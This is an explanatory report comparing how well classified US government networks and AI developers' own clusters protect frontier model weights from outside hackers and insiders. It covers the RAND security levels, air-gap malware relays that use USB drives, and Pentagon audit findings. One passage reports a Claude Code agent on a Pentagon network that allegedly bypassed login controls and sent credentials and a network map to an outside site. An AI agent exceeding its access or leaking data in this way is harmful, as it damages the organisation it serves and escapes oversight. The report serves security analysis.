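# Whether classified government networks protect frontier AI weights better than developers' own clusters

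## What does it mean to hold frontier weights on a classified network or on a developer's cluster?

Frontier AI weights are the files of learned numbers that make up the most capable AI models. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights on large computing clusters they own or rent, and serve customers from there over the internet. The US government now also holds working copies on classified networks, the separate computer systems that carry its military, intelligence and nuclear secrets.

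Breaking into a classified network from abroad is hard. Theft by insiders is easier, because a very large workforce with security clearances runs and uses those networks, and some quite junior people in it can read and copy other users' files. Whether government custody makes theft more or less likely therefore depends on whether the main concern is foreign hackers or insiders. It also depends on whether the government's copy replaces the developer's or adds to it.

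### The file, and why a copy is enough

Every current frontier model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. They start at random values, and training adjusts them in small steps, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the outputs are good. The developer then saves the final weights.

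Producing that file costs far more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies most of the vocabulary in this area, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models date from 2023 and the figures have changed since, but the gap is the reason anyone would steal weights rather than train their own.

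A thief who has the weights still needs computers to run them and the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but neither is much of an obstacle. RAND points out that the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

Copying also strips away the developer's control. A developer can watch what customers ask for, block requests and close accounts, because the model runs on machines it controls. None of that travels with the file. And since copying leaves the original where it was, the owner may not notice, and nobody can call a copy back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; its references are to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. For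 those models there is nothing left to steal, and they drop out of the comparison.)

The size of the file is simple to work out:

$$\text{size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A parameter is one learned number. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up $10^{12} \times 2$ bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At a lower precision of one byte each, it takes up 1 TB. One trillion is an illustrative figure, since the leading developers mostly don't publish their parameter counts, but it is roughly the right size. RAND said in 2024 that the weights of frontier models already took up terabytes, and expected them to grow.

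RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, since a very large transfer is easier to notice and stop. That holds for theft over a network. Two terabytes is $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which takes about four and a half hours to move at a gigabit per second and about 185 days over a connection that hardware limits to a megabit per second. Size is much less of an obstacle for someone who has physical access to the machine and permission to plug in a device. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and one that writes a gigabyte per second is full in a little over half an hour.

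Weights are still the easiest part of an AI company's knowledge to lock up, because they are a single digital object and their holder can decide where it goes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to the techniques behind the models. It found those techniques far harder to contain, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak in a short conversation.

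### What a developer's cluster has to do

A developer-run cluster is a set of data centres, full of specialised chips, that the company controls but does not necessarily own. It has several jobs at once. RAND lists the settings in which weights need protection:

- training, where the weights come into being;
- research on trained models, for example fine-tuning, which means further training for a narrower purpose;
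- use of the model by the company's own staff;
- service to the public through an API, a connection by which customers send requests and get answers back;
- installation on the premises of another organisation, which then runs the model independently.

Serving the public makes the weights harder to isolate. Customers expect answers at any hour, so the machines that hold the weights in memory must connect, through however many intermediate layers, to the open internet. Customers receive only the model's output, but an outsider (an attacker with no authorised access) can try to reach the weights through that connection. RAND also sees an opportunity for the defender, because most legitimate uses of a model do not require anyone to read out the full weights. A developer can therefore put them behind a narrow interface that takes in questions, returns answers and is built to resist copying.

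Researchers, by contrast, like to keep the weights they are working on within reach. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to confine them to data centres over time. This is one speaker's impression, with no company named, but it suggests that a developer's weights may not all be kept in one secure place.

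### What counts as a classified network

The US government classifies its secrets at three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. To see any of them, a person needs a clearance, which is government approval for that level after a background investigation, and a need to know, which means that their job requires the particular information. The computer systems follow the same levels, and four kinds of system matter for AI weights.

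SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the Defense Department's wide-area network for information classified up to Secret. It works much like the internet, with email, web pages and shared drives, but is not connected to it.

JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, does the same for top secret material and sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra access lists. The intelligence agencies rely on it.

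The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains that classified clouds have security classes called Impact Levels, which come under the Defense Information Systems Agency. Impact Level 6 is for storing and processing information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Impact Level 7 is the tier above, for more sensitive systems. Commercial companies supply much of the cloud, so the name "government network" can mislead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a Secret Cloud region designed to meet the Defense Department's cloud security rules, and it also has a Top Secret counterpart. Weights in such a region are on a classified network, but the machines are provided by a company.

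Finally, the national laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons have classified supercomputers. These are plainly government computers, located at the laboratories, and they have far fewer users than SIPRNet.

A classified enclave is a separate, accredited part of such a network with its own machines and access list. A cloud region or a supercomputer can be an enclave. Enclaves have an air gap, meaning no connection to the internet, so users inside cannot send questions to a developer's servers. Any model that answers questions inside an enclave must therefore have its weights there. The next section covers how well the air gap holds.

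GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, had over 1.3 million users within five months, but it is for unclassified work, so that figure is not a count of people near weights on a classified network. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, distinguishes GenAI.mil from the classified systems and notes that they differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels.

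### The yardstick: five attackers, five levels

Calling a network or cluster "secure" means little unless we say which attackers it is secure against. RAND defined five classes of attacker, called "operational capacity" categories (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker class it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

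| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Standard the system must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stops them |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stops most |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | 10, experienced | Several months | Up to $1 million | Likely stops them |
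| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Likely stops most |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold at SL2, a hundredfold at SL3, tenfold at SL4 and a hundredfold at SL5. At the top two levels, the attacker also has state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. SL4 means stopping "most" operations of a kind that the top nations can each mount more than a hundred times a year. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed. RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker, and covers only what one "could plausibly"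 claim.

RAND lists security measures for each level, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL3, the developer keeps weights in central storage, lets authorised users reach them only through software that makes copying hard, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and runs a programme to catch insiders who misuse their access. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off even while a chip is processing it. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, and frequent device inspections. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

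The SL5 list also asks for protection equivalent to what the government requires for top secret compartmented information. This is probably the main reason people propose holding weights on classified networks. A top secret enclave already has network isolation and vetted staff, while a developer would have to put both in place. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community.

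But a top secret network does not necessarily meet SL5 for weights, because the top secret standard is only one item on the SL5 list. Others include transfer rules so strict that even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND also thought that running a model for users at that level would need specialised hardware that nobody had developed. An enclave accredited to guard documents may not have any of this.

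Another problem with the scale affects the comparison between governments and companies. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal gangs, SL3, because defending against either costs roughly the same. The insider RAND describes has little money or hacking skill but a lot of access, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior member of the research team. But a foreign intelligence service can also recruit such a person or get its own candidate hired, and RAND includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants among its methods of attack. An insider working for a state has an employee's access and the backing of an SL5 attacker. A site could therefore hold off most state hackers and still lose its weights to a technician. RAND says that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a single rating for a site can hide the difference that matters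 here. It is better to give each setting two ratings, one for outsiders and one for insiders.

RAND built the security levels from the literature and from interviews and workshops with experts in government, the security industry and AI companies, not from measurements. Those experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow an SL5 operation. The scale is good for specifying a threat, but much weaker as proof that a given site can withstand it.

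### Where the weights are in late 2026

The clearest case of frontier weights on a government machine is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models, which reason in steps before answering, and move Venado to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that Microsoft would take part in the deployment and that OpenAI researchers with clearances would advise on safety. By 28 August, Venado had moved to the classified network and was running o3, then the laboratory's newest OpenAI model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, which has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips.

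Anthropic's models reached classified systems through the cloud. The company announced a special line called Claude Gov in June 2025, and a person familiar with it said the models could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The product table in Anthropic's *Claude for Government* lists these models as available for classified use through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

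In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks.

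The arrangement with Anthropic then broke down over contract terms. The company wanted terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk early in 2026. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the end of February. On 1 May (DefenseScoop, 2026), the department, by then calling itself the War Department, announced a much wider set of agreements. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will deploy on both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

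The eight companies may have fewer than eight sets of secret frontier weights between them. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (the parent of xAI, which makes the Grok models) have leading models and keep the weights secret. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are large cloud suppliers and may mostly be providing the machines. Reflection is a startup that DW describes as making open-source AI, and a thief gains nothing by stealing weights that are freely available. The announcement also lists agreements, which are weaker evidence of deployment than a list of running systems would be.

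Evidence of use came in September, when Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of that month. According to Vincent, Michael also said that soldiers who use Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's models. They found Grok faster than both, he said. These accounts give good reason to think that weights from at least OpenAI and xAI were in classified systems by the autumn of 2026. Google has an agreement too, but Michael did not mention its models among those in use on Maven.

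Michael was talking about workloads, which can be moved elsewhere without deleting the Claude weights, so it is unclear whether the weights were deleted. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that the National Security Agency uses limited-release models to look for exploitable flaws in software, which may or may not mean that the weights are on the agency's own machines. The number of copies across all these systems is not public.

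### An added copy or sole custody

Government custody can mean an added copy, where the government holds the weights and the developer keeps its own copy, or sole custody, where the government holds the only copies.

As of late 2026, every documented deployment of a frontier model on a classified network has added a copy of the weights to those the developer already holds. OpenAI was selling access to o3 while the model also ran on Venado. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude are commercial products that their developers serve worldwide from their own clusters. No public source describes a developer handing over a frontier model and deleting its own copies.

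Putting an additional copy on a classified network leaves the developer's cluster as exposed to theft as before and gives thieves a second target, however secure that network is. Asking which of the two is more secure would be enough only if the weights were held in just one of them. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its methods of attack and warns that they can undo otherwise comprehensive security. A later section works through the arithmetic of the combined risk.

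Developers also keep different amounts of control over added copies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety software and has cleared engineers on hand. It rules out installing models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. OpenAI gives autonomous weapons as the reason, but the rule also improves security by keeping weights out of drones that could be captured. Anthropic has described having far less control. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks, as Newsday reported. Axios (2026) adds that in the same filing Anthropic denied having any visibility into the deployed model or any "kill switch". Both companies had an interest in how they described their control, since OpenAI was defending its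 deal to the public and Anthropic was arguing that it posed no threat to the military's supply chain. If both descriptions are accurate, a developer can have staff beside one added copy and no visibility into another, and it would have to rely on the government to tell it if the second were stolen.

Fine-tuning may come closest to giving the government sole custody of weights. Pistillo and colleagues note reports that the department's data has been used to further train models. If anyone fine-tunes a model on secret data inside an enclave, the resulting weights would probably have to stay there, and the government would hold the only copy of that version. The original model would still be on the developer's cluster, with nearly all of the capability that a thief would want.

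## How well do classified enclaves keep out attackers from outside?

The air gap makes weights in a classified enclave much harder for a foreign hacker to steal than weights in a developer's cluster. Malware has still entered classified US networks on a USB drive, and Pentagon auditors have repeatedly found known, unpatched software flaws there. But a thief would also have to get a terabyte or more back out, and the known attacks on isolated networks mostly targeted documents, which are much smaller.

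### The defences, in the order an attacker meets them

Most break-ins at companies start with something the attacker can reach over the internet, such as a login page or an employee's inbox. An air gap removes these ways in. It also stops malware inside the enclave from contacting a server that the attacker controls, which malware on an ordinary network usually does to collect instructions and send out stolen files. The air gap does not keep out malware that a person carries in, or software that was malicious before the government installed it.

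The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, is a good test of how well isolation keeps out attackers. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the report on securing weights, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Hackers, probably from a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a software supplier, and some 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers targeted more than 200 of these organisations, including the Pentagon, and had access for about 14 months. An isolated network that imported the same update would also have had the backdoor, but the malware needed the internet to receive commands and send files to the hackers.

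Classified networks exchange some data with other networks, because maps, reports and software updates have to move between levels of classification. The data passes through cross-domain solutions, combinations of hardware and software that check it and let through only what the rules allow. These stop malware from simply sending a secret file to an unclassified machine, but they are weaker against malicious content in a permitted format, and they can have flaws. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviewed them in fiscal year 2023 and described the work in a chapter titled *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. DOT&E did not find that the systems fail, but it concluded that it needed to examine further how well they withstand attack, and it placed them under formal oversight.

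An enclave that holds model weights can have a very narrow connection out, since only the model's answers have to leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a physical limit on the bandwidth out of any such enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if the other defences fail. The document is the first draft of a standard by a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from AI developers and government. It is not public whether today's government enclaves have a physical bandwidth limit of this kind.

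SIPRNet and JWICS connect sites around the world over cables that the government can't guard for their whole length. Devices certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) encrypt everything at one end of a link and decrypt it at the other, so someone who taps the cable gets nothing readable. But an attacker who controls a computer at either end can read the data as its users do. The draft standard calls for two encryptors in a row from different suppliers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two", so that one flawed product doesn't expose the link. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether a long link can be secure against a state. In their design, each weight enclave stays in a single facility, and transfers above the bandwidth limit go by encrypted drive.

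Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, including their walls, alarms, door controls and soundproofing. Such a room stops burglars and makes it hard to plant a microphone or plug a device into a server. This is important for AI hardware because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from what they promise to protect against. The room doesn't stop a person with a valid badge or protect against equipment that someone tampered with before delivery. The draft also suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres. Because the directive applies to compartmented intelligence, it covers JWICS, but rooms for ordinary Secret material on SIPRNet don't have to meet it.

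Computers also give themselves away physically, through radio emissions, power use, heat and sound. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of these stray signals and for the defences against them, such as metal shielding and filters on power lines. Nevo's example of what an eavesdropper can do is RSA, a common type of encryption, which raises one number to the power of another. Take $c^{13}$. In binary, 13 is 1101. The computer starts from 1 and goes through the digits from left to right. For each digit it squares its running result, and for each 1 it also multiplies by $c$:

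$$1 \xrightarrow{\text{square, multiply}} c \xrightarrow{\text{square, multiply}} c^3 \xrightarrow{\text{square}} c^6 \xrightarrow{\text{square, multiply}} c^{13}$$

Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so anyone who can measure a chip's power use closely enough can read off the exponent's binary digits, such as 1101. In RSA, that exponent is the secret key. The attack is old, and good software now disguises the pattern, but the principle applies to any chip.

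Stray signals leak data far too slowly for an attacker to steal the weights that way. A 2 TB file would take about 500 years at 1,000 bits per second, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about four minutes at one bit per second. Shielding therefore mostly protects keys, and a thief with a key would still need to get the encrypted file from somewhere else, such as a stolen drive or a tapped cable.

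The last defence is a limit on removable media (USB sticks, external drives and discs). A ban stops a careless employee from plugging in an infected stick, but it always has exceptions, because an isolated network often gets its own updates on a drive. Nevo said that dropping infected sticks in a car park works on ordinary organisations and has worked at several American nuclear sites, but he didn't say on which of their networks. He also described a USB cable, sold for $180, that hides a radio device. A ban on sticks might overlook the cable, though a properly shielded room should block its signal.

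### How malware has crossed air gaps

In the autumn of 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, that someone had inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the worm had copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel 2010), an article from the Pentagon's own press service, reports that Lynn considered this the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. The Pentagon banned flash drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

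Some of the people who cleaned up the 2008 Pentagon infection doubted that it was an attack. They told Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, that they had never established who was behind it. The worm was a variant of a three-year-old one that the security company Symantec rated a very low risk, and the military could have contained it by turning off "autorun", the Windows feature that starts programs on a drive when someone plugs it in. Lynn stood by the claim that foreign spies were responsible but declined to give the forensic evidence.

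If the doubters were right, the episode is more embarrassing, because a mediocre worm got into classified networks without anyone aiming it at them. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later. But no public evidence shows that any secrets got out. The worm could open a backdoor and contact a distant server, but Shachtman points out that SIPRNet and JWICS had only very limited connections to the internet through which it could do so. Although the malware crossed the air gap, the gap may well have prevented it from sending data out.

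Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and most of them attribute to the United States and Israel, was far more sophisticated. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. The worm travelled on USB drives and used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so it could infect a computer when a user merely opened the drive to view its files. It then searched for Siemens software that programs industrial equipment, and altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

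Sabotage of this kind only has to cross the gap once. Stealing something takes a return journey, and spies have built tools for that as well. They generally work in four steps:

1. The malware infects an internet-connected computer whose user also works on the isolated network.
2. It waits for a USB drive and copies itself onto it.
3. On the isolated computer, it collects files and hides them on the drive.
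4. When the drive comes back to the connected computer, the malware sends the files out and picks up new orders.

ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed 17 sets of espionage tools for air-gapped networks from a 15-year period. SecurityWeek reported that all 17 used USB drives and attacked Windows, and that the oldest, USBStealer, dates back to 2005, though nobody described it in public until 2014. With delays that long, the public record probably misses several current tools. It also leans towards Windows, because that is mostly what an antivirus company can see. AI servers usually run Linux, so these tools would not work on the machines that hold the weights, although they might work on the terminals that staff use to reach them.

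The method has hardly changed since. In 2019 the group GoldenJackal attacked the air-gapped systems of a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. It later attacked a government organisation in the European Union with a new set of tools, using some infected computers to gather files, some to pass on commands and some to send the stolen material out, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). In the newest example, a North Korean campaign uses removable drives to carry commands and information to and from isolated computers. The security company Zscaler found it in December 2025, and Park (2026) describes it in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*. None of these later cases involves an American classified network,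 but the Pentagon's networks also need people to carry data in and out.

Such a relay works well for stealing diplomatic cables but poorly for stealing frontier weights, which are much larger, unless the attacker has someone inside who will knowingly carry the drive. Suppose the malware can hide 1 GB on a drive without anyone noticing, and the drive crosses the gap once each working day. A 2 TB file would need 2,000 trips, or about eight years. Using all of a 64 GB stick would cut that to 32 trips, but its owner would find it full. These figures are illustrative, and a courier who regularly carries large drives would need far fewer trips.

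### What Pentagon testers and auditors have found

In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E assessed cyber defences at nine of the military's combatant commands and in four of the services. Its red teams, which imitate foreign hackers, found that most outer defences worked, but teams that got inside generally achieved their objectives. DOT&E added that a persistent attacker is very likely to get through any perimeter eventually. A year earlier, it had written that its assessments over many years supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks.

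DOT&E doesn't separate classified from unclassified networks in these results, so they don't measure SIPRNet's security on its own. They suggest that perimeter defenses are stronger than internal ones. The red teams were short of staff and had lost many of their most experienced members, so a leading intelligence service would probably do better. But DOT&E singled out some well-defended enclaves that had improved over several rounds of testing, and a small enclave for weights could be tested and improved the same way.

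DOT&E's remarks about commercial clouds are more worrying for weights. By 2023 the department was quickly moving classified data into these clouds, but DOT&E could not test the suppliers' proprietary infrastructure independently because it had little access to it. Claude and ChatGPT reached classified networks through such clouds. In 2023 the department's cloud contracts and recent legislation already required realistic tests, and some may have taken place since.

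In 2018, auditors from the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, visited five sites that held technical information on ballistic missile defence. Euronews (2018) reported that administrators at three of the sites had not kept up with fixing known flaws on classified networks, including one considered critical since 1990. Basic protection such as antivirus software was also missing, according to Threatpost's *U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense System Rife with Security Holes*.

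The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had fixed problems that earlier audits had found at the points where people connect to the network. Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon's Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk* (2019) reports that the services had not satisfied the earlier recommendations, and blames lax management of access. In December 2024 the inspector general also reported on mobile devices for classified work, which extend the classified network beyond guarded rooms. Biometric Update's *Classified DOD mobile devices found to have 'significant' security holes* lists weaknesses in how officials secured the devices and verified who was using them.

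These audits cover networks where many people handle documents. An enclave with one supercomputer and a short access list may be much better run, but no public audit covers an enclave that holds frontier weights.

### An agent on the Pentagon's unclassified network

News of a "Pentagon breach" often concerns a network that is not a classified enclave. On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor at Accenture, a consulting company, had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *A Claude agent ran inside a Pentagon network for two months* (Constantin, 2026) summarises WIRED's account. The contractor gave the agent login details so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. Those details gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. During its two months on the network, the agent appears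 to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that the US standards agency had flagged as high-risk.

Accenture denies wrongdoing. It told WIRED that an independent investigation had found the allegations "to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It didn't say who had conducted the investigation. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

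The system was on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. A personal Claude account must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the contractor could not have run the agent on SIPRNet, and an agent there could not have sent passwords to a public website. If WIRED's account is right, the incident shows how easily an employee can open a connected network to the outside, but it is poor evidence about how well classified enclaves keep attackers out.

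凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, says there was no evidence that hackers had reached classified systems, but that developers test some tools on NIPRNet before moving them to isolated networks. Someone with the leaked credentials could therefore reach those networks indirectly, by putting a backdoor into a tool that the government then moves across the air gap. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that the government's automated code checks look for mistakes and may not recognise a deliberate backdoor. Nobody has shown that this happened, and such a backdoor would have the same difficulty as agent.btz in getting anything out.

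Microsoft's "digital escorts" are a similar case. ProPublica reported that engineers, some of them in China, maintained government cloud systems while an American escort supervised. The arrangement covered the government's most sensitive data below the classified level, so it too is evidence about unclassified networks rather than classified enclaves.

### Patches arrive late

Isolation makes a system harder to patch. A company can often install a security fix within hours of its release. For an enclave, someone has to download the fix on a connected machine, check it, move it across the air gap, test it and install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to see which flaw it closes.

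Slow patching is getting more dangerous. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (2026) reviews 12 audits from March 2019 to May 2026, across a department with more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networks and cloud environments. Auditors repeatedly found that staff didn't scan consistently for flaws, left known ones open and installed updates late. The department had dealt with 35 of their 41 recommendations, yet auditors still found unfixed critical flaws in 2026. They wrote that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours rather than weeks. They cited an AI model that found more than 10,000 serious flaws during testing and produced working attacks on every major operating system and web browser. They warned that an adversary using this model would outpace the department's ability to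 respond.

The air gap isn't the only cause of the delay, since connected networks had the same problems. A flaw that was critical in 1990 was still unfixed in 2018 because of neglect.

A late patch also matters less in an enclave than on a server that faces the internet, because the attacker has to get in first. Once the attacker is inside, unfixed flaws matter a great deal, because they help malware move from the terminal where it arrived to the servers that hold the weights. The 2023 red teams did most of their damage at that stage. In April 2025 the inspector general warned that attackers could use weaknesses in ordinary systems to get into national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks.

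AI software probably makes it harder to keep attackers out of an enclave. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" by the standards of other software. Outsiders rarely audit the built-in software of AI chips, and the programs for training models depend on long chains of other programs, any of which may have flaws. An enclave that runs a frontier model has to import much of this software and keep it up to date across the air gap.

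### What security level this amounts to

No outside expert seems to have published a RAND security level for existing classified enclaves. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest. Their task force had input from a former NSA cybersecurity director and from the security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of the draft. It borrows heavily from classified practice, including ICD 705 and TEMPEST. They plan to compare Impact Level 6 with SL5 later, which suggests that accreditation at Impact Level 6 isn't enough for SL5. The draft also requires that only approved, signed code run next to the weights, which goes well beyond what auditors have seen on ordinary classified networks.

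SL4 is a reasonable guess for how well a small, well-run top secret enclave resists outsiders. The air gap removes the methods that most state hacking operations rely on, and a file of several terabytes is very hard to smuggle out without help from inside. An enclave on SIPRNet probably deserves a lower rating, because it has many more terminals around it and auditors describe a poor patching record. The evidence doesn't support SL5 for either kind of enclave, particularly in commercial clouds that the Pentagon's testers could not get access to test in 2023.

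## Who can reach files on a classified network from the inside?

About four million people hold US security clearances, but only a tiny fraction of them could copy the weights out of any one enclave. The government doesn't publish how many could. A fair guess is tens of people for a small enclave, and more if the enclave depends on a large network's shared services. Many of them are probably contractors, and on military networks a few may be technicians in their early twenties.

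### How many people are cleared

The last full public count of people eligible for classified information is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible, but nearly 1.3 million of them had no access. Agencies approve such people in advance because their posts are sensitive and they might need access at short notice.

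| People, 1 October 2019 | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff, including military, with access | 1,090,170 | 605,579 | 1,695,749 |
| Contractors with access | 472,398 | 472,576 | 944,974 |
| Others with access | 135,230 | 173,803 | 309,033 |
| All with access | 1,697,798 | 1,251,958 | 2,949,756 |
| Eligible but without access | 1,162,079 | 132,102 | 1,294,181 |
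| All eligible | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

Most of the "others" are government staff and contractors in a database that doesn't record employee type. Contractors made up at least 38 percent of the people with access to top secret material, so private companies employ much of the workforce around the most sensitive networks. ODNI counted military personnel and civilian officials together, but most cleared people work for the military in some way. Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* gives a total of about 3.6 million cleared service members, civilians and contractors at the Defense Department in 2021.

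These numbers are old. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) noted that ODNI had released no such report for any year after 2019. No later count by clearance level seems to be public, and more recent statements are vaguer. Defense One (2025) reported that David Cattler, director of the agency that does most background investigations, told reporters in December 2024 that the agency had enrolled "roughly four million clearance holders" in automated checks.

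The total may have grown since. The Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body in charge of vetting reform, publishes a chart of the military's cleared population. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) attributes a steady rise to a surge in hiring. But the chart includes some people who have left their jobs and are still eligible, and it omits four large intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

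The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies in 2024. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found 14 of them inaccurate, nine by half or more, and another 10 incomplete. Some of the seven agencies are tiny, so these errors may barely change the national total. "About four million" is still a usable figure, but a more precise one would not be justified.

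### From a clearance to a copy of the weights

Besides a clearance, someone trying to steal a weights file needs an account on the surrounding network, an accepted need to know, a login on the enclave's own machines, permission to read the file there, and a way to get a terabyte or more of data out. The public figures on how many people meet each requirement get worse at each step.

Many people have accounts on classified networks. SIPRNet, the Secret-level network, had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users at about 2,000 locations in March 2011. Takai and Ferguson (2011), two Pentagon officials, gave these figures in *Joint Statement for the Record*, their testimony to a Senate committee after WikiLeaks published files from the network. Doug Cossa, then chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said in December 2023 that JWICS, the Top Secret network,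 had "over a million users" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

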